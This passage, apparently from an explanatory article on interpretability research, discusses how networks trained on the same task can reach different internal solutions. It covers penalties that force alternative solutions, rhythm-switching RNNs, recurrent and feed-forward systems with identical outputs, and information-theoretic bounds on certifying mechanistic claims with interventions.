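The best evidence that the task matters comes from context-dependent integration, which both studies used. In this task, the network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to add up only the signal that the cue selects. Turner and colleagues found that networks trained on it differed in how large their errors were on unusual inputs, but not in kind. They therefore found several types of solution on their own tasks and essentially one on this task, which came from the earlier study.

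Whether two networks agree also depends on what we compare, because they can share an algorithm while their weights have little in common. The Kempner Institute's *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that more complex tasks make the dynamics of trained networks more alike but their weights more varied. Stronger feature learning, meaning that training changes the hidden representations more, has the same two effects. Larger networks and penalties on their structure reduce variation in weights, dynamics and behaviour.

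### Forcing a network to find another solution

If thousands of networks reach the same solution, it is tempting to conclude that the task requires it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this by penalising new networks for resembling earlier ones. They first trained a reference network normally. They then trained a second network to minimise

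$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda S, \qquad S = 1 - \min_M \frac{\lVert R_2 M - R_1\rVert^2}{\lVert R_1\rVert^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary error on the task and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R_1$ and $R_2$ hold the two networks' activity on the same inputs, without the part that directly determines the output, since that part has to be similar if both networks give the right outputs. $S$ is the share of the reference network's activity that weighted sums of the new network's units can predict. In practice, the calculation includes a small term to keep it stable. The loss for a third network penalizes resemblance to either of the first two.

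Qian and Pehlevan's penalty measures how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's. A new network can't lower this penalty by keeping a full copy of the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity, because the copy would still predict the reference network's activity. If the penalty measured prediction in the other direction, adding that activity would lower the penalty without changing the solution, because the reference network's activity can't predict it.

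On the context-dependent integration task, all the normally trained networks learned the usual solution, in which the running total moves along a line of nearly stable states. This held for ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. The penalised networks used oscillations instead. On the three-bit memory task, the first penalised network had no stable fixed points, and its output was slightly but noticeably imperfect.

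These results show that a network can do the memory task without stable fixed points, at least if small errors are acceptable, which changes how we should read Maheswaranathan and colleagues' finding. Ordinary training strongly favours stable fixed points, and repeating it from new random starts rarely produces networks that work in other ways.

The alternative networks also behaved differently outside normal conditions. In a third task, the network had to remember an angle despite noise. The first penalised network did much better than normal networks when the noise was strong and the delay took up most of the trial, but much worse when the delay was short. The normal networks usually did better under training conditions. Qian and Pehlevan made only two alternatives per task, so their results show that other solutions exist but give little indication of how many there are.

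Some of their differences would also mislead a diagnostic classifier. In the integration task, a linear classifier could easily decode the cue from the normal networks' activity. In the first penalised network, only a nonlinear classifier reached similar accuracy, even though the network clearly used the cue.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, offer an explanation of why training usually produces one kind of solution. They studied a linear network that receives a number and must output it after a fixed delay. One solution holds the number in a single persistent pattern of activity, which requires only small weights. Another passes it along a chain of units and amplifies it just before the output is due, which requires large weights but little activity. Both solutions output the right number after the delay,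 but their outputs can differ at other times, when the task doesn't specify an output. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds the persistent solution. The solutions that use the least activity are the most sensitive to noise.

### Switching rhythms by suppression or cancellation

Networks that behave alike can learn to compute differently without a special penalty when the task leaves enough freedom. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units each to switch between four rhythms. A brief pulse signals which rhythm to produce, and the output is the average of all the units. Training scored only the share of the output's power that fell in the correct frequency range.

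The networks switched from the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) to the faster beta rhythm (14–29 Hz) in two ways. In seven networks, the units largely stopped oscillating at the alpha frequency. In the other 13, the units kept oscillating at that frequency, but their peaks and troughs cancelled in the average. For example, if one unit follows $\sin(\omega t)$ and another follows $-\sin(\omega t)$, both oscillate but their average is always zero.

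In one network that used cancellation, the units' alpha oscillations were on average almost twice as strong after the switch as before, yet alpha vanished from the output. Yamaguti and Nakamura counted a network as using cancellation if its units kept more than a tenth of their alpha amplitude on average. This threshold is low, but the networks fell into two separate groups, so its exact value probably matters little.

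A simple further test would be to average only half of the units. In a network that relies on cancellation, the old rhythm should reappear unless the units in that half also cancel each other out.

Other findings held much more widely. Fixing the fastest 10% of the units at their average values reduced the beta and gamma (30–50 Hz) rhythms to almost nothing in the typical network. Fixing the slowest 10% left 79% of the beta power and 96% of the gamma power. Someone who studied only one network could not have known that its dependence on fast units was typical but its way of switching from alpha to beta was not. For this reason, Yamaguti and Nakamura warn against drawing conclusions from a single training run. Lakretz and colleagues had taken a similar precaution by checking their account of grammatical number in 20 networks trained on Italian.

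### Two systems with identical input and output

These trained networks behave only approximately alike. He and colleagues built two small systems whose input–output behaviour is exactly the same at one delay, so we can calculate how informative each kind of evidence is.

The first system is a recurrent network of four units. At each step, a unit becomes active if an odd number of the other three were active at the previous step. The units make occasional random errors, and follow this rule with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input and reads it two steps later as the output.

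To see what this system computes, write $s_i = -1$ if unit $i$ is active and $s_i = 1$ if it is not. A product of these values is −1 exactly when an odd number of the units are active. Without errors, the next value of each unit is therefore the product of the other three, and two steps give

$$s_1(t+2) = (s_1s_3s_4)(s_1s_2s_4)(s_1s_2s_3) = s_1^3s_2^2s_3^2s_4^2 = s_1$$

where all the values on the right are those at time $t$. The output is a copy of the input, and the other units' starting values cancel.

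Errors make the copy unreliable. A unit that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the average agreement between input and output by $2p-1$. The four factors are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155. The output therefore matches the input with probability $(1+0.155)/2$, or about 57.8%.

The second system is a feed-forward chain. After the experimenter sets the first unit, a fresh coin toss sets its value at every step. Each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697. After two steps, the input reaches unit 3, the output. The output's agreement with the input is then $(2 \times 0.697 - 1)^2 = 0.155$, the same as in the recurrent system.

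Therefore, no number of trials at this delay can distinguish the two networks. He and colleagues show that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart of this kind for any chosen delay, much like the unrolled copy.

But if the experimenter waits two more steps, the recurrent system copies its input once more and matches the original value about 51.2% of the time. The chain has lost the input by then and matches the value 50% of the time. This difference is so small that reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the recurrent system would take more than 10,000 trials on average. A longer chain could remove even that difference.

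### What one internal recording is worth

Recording unit 2 after a single step is much more efficient. In the recurrent system, unit 2 depends on units 1, 3 and 4, while in the chain it copies unit 1. If units 3 and 4 start with the same value, their effects cancel and unit 2 tends to copy unit 1 in both systems. If they start with different values, unit 2 in the recurrent system tends to take the opposite value to unit 1.

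He and colleagues assume that the recording is wrong 10% of the time. The table shows how often the recorded value of unit 2 should match unit 1:

| Units 3 and 4 at the start | Recurrent system | Chain | Average evidence per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 74% | 66% | 0.016 |
| Different | 26% | 66% | 0.329 |

The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible outcome, it takes the logarithm of how much more probable the true system makes that outcome than the rival does, and averages these values over the outcomes that the true system produces:

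$$\text{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If both kinds of start are equally common, the average is 0.172 per trial. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 requires a total of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, which takes about $3.0/0.172 \approx 17$ trials, the figure in the paper. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

Well-chosen test cases make the recording more useful. If an experimenter always starts units 3 and 4 with different values, every trial provides 0.329, so about nine trials are enough.

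Partial recordings can still fail to show how a system is organised internally. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the experimenter records only three of the four units, and systems with very different internal organisation produce identical one-step recordings. More data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. Intervening on a hidden unit can reveal differences that passive recording misses.

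### The minimum cost of a claim

Normally there are many rivals rather than one. He and colleagues consider claims that some quantity in a mechanism exceeds a threshold, such as the claim that a certain set of units carries the answer more than 90% of the time. A mechanism falsifies the claim if the quantity is at or below the threshold. The experimenter can choose among several actions, each of which sets up the system in some way and records the result. The information distance from the true mechanism $\theta$ to the nearest falsifying one is

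$$D^*(\theta) = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\,\text{KL}(P_\theta^a \parallel P_{\theta'}^a)$$

Here $P_\theta^a$ gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes of action $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use $a$. For each way of dividing the trials among the actions, one falsifying mechanism $\theta'$ is hardest to tell apart from the true one. $D^*$ is the evidence per trial against this rival under the division that makes that evidence largest.

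He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for when to stop an experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the rule may assert it with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the mechanism. They prove that any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. The numerator is the evidence the experimenter needs against every falsifying mechanism to keep the error rate that low, and the nearest one yields at most $D^*$ per trial. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the numerator is again $\log 20$.

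If $D^*$ is zero, some falsifying mechanism can match the data exactly or arbitrarily closely. The experimenter can then certify the claim with probability at most $\alpha$, however many trials they run. This happens when an experimenter wants to show that the first system is recurrent but can only set its input and read its output two steps later.

The bound is nearly achievable. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, an experimenter who knows nothing about the mechanism in advance can reach it by choosing each action based on the results so far.

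### Thirty networks that compute parity

He and colleagues also trained 30 GRUs with six hidden units to give the running parity of strings of six bits. All 30 were right every time. The researchers then used interchange interventions to look for the smallest set of units that carries the answer in each network. They ran the network on a base string and a donor string of three bits each, copied the chosen units from the donor run into the base run, and then had the network read three more bits.

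There are 512 combinations of base, donor and ending, so they could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units. At a threshold of 90%, the networks needed different numbers of units:

| Units needed | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

The 90% threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the base and donor have the same parity in half of the combinations. An intervention that copied nothing would therefore succeed about half the time. A set of units can pass the threshold with a success rate only a little above 80% on pairs with different parity.

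The differences are also in how the networks store parity, not necessarily in the algorithm they use. Network A needs two units and the sign-flipping network needs one, but both reduce to the same two-state machine. The 30 GRUs could all reduce to it too, or some of them may compute different functions on strings longer than six bits. Testing them on longer strings, as Turner and colleagues did with intervals, would help to tell which is true.

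A small change can also move a network from one row of the table to another. As one GRU trained, the success rate of the best set of three units rose past 90%, so the number of units needed fell from four to three. The network's accuracy on the task hardly changed.

A set that only just passes the threshold takes many interventions to certify. If the best set succeeds 94% of the time, the bound for showing that it exceeds 90% is about 290 interventions, but if it succeeds 91% of the time, the bound is about 5,200. Cutting the gap to a quarter multiplies the number of interventions by roughly sixteen or more, because the evidence from each trial shrinks approximately with the square of the gap.

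The result extends beyond small GRUs. He et al. studied ten training runs of a transformer language model that differed only in their random seeds. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on a task about which of two people receives an object. Two runs needed only one attention head to carry the answer, four needed two, and three needed three. In the tenth run, the smallest sufficient set the researchers found had five heads.

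### Behaviour as part of the evidence

He and colleagues describe behaviour as weak evidence for claims about mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) replies that behaviour defines what a mechanism has to explain, so behavioural and mechanistic evidence belong together.

The experiments with the 30 GRUs support this reply. An interchange intervention succeeds only if the output changes in the right way, so the researchers had to know what the network should do before they could identify which units held the answer. Behaviour also helps researchers decide what to examine inside a network. The countdown network's early Go pulse on long intervals showed where its path through the hidden states led, which would have been less clear from recordings on the training intervals alone.

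Despite this reply, behavioural evidence is still not sufficient. As with the unrolled copy, outputs at a fixed delay can support a claim about what a system computes, but not the claim that information travels round a loop.

Researchers therefore need to state what they would count as a different mechanism. Turner et al. treat two solutions as different if their activity on training inputs or their responses outside the training range differ qualitatively, and they urge others to be equally explicit. He et al. count units at a fixed threshold. Two networks could easily be the same under one rule and different under the other.

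Testing every set of units on a few inputs and reporting any that score above the threshold can lead to false conclusions. A set whose true success rate is exactly 90% has about a 60% chance of scoring higher than that in 32 trials, and with six units there are 41 sets of at most three to test. When He and colleagues applied this approach to false claims about their GRUs, it accepted them at least 87% of the time, while their certificate accepted them at most 1.4% of the time.

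He et al. propose that experimenters register each claim before testing it, as in clinical trials, along with the number of interventions they expect the test to need. They did this for seven language models, listing the candidate sets of attention heads and predicting a range for the number of interventions each certificate would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, and 89% of the certificates needed a number of interventions within the predicted range.
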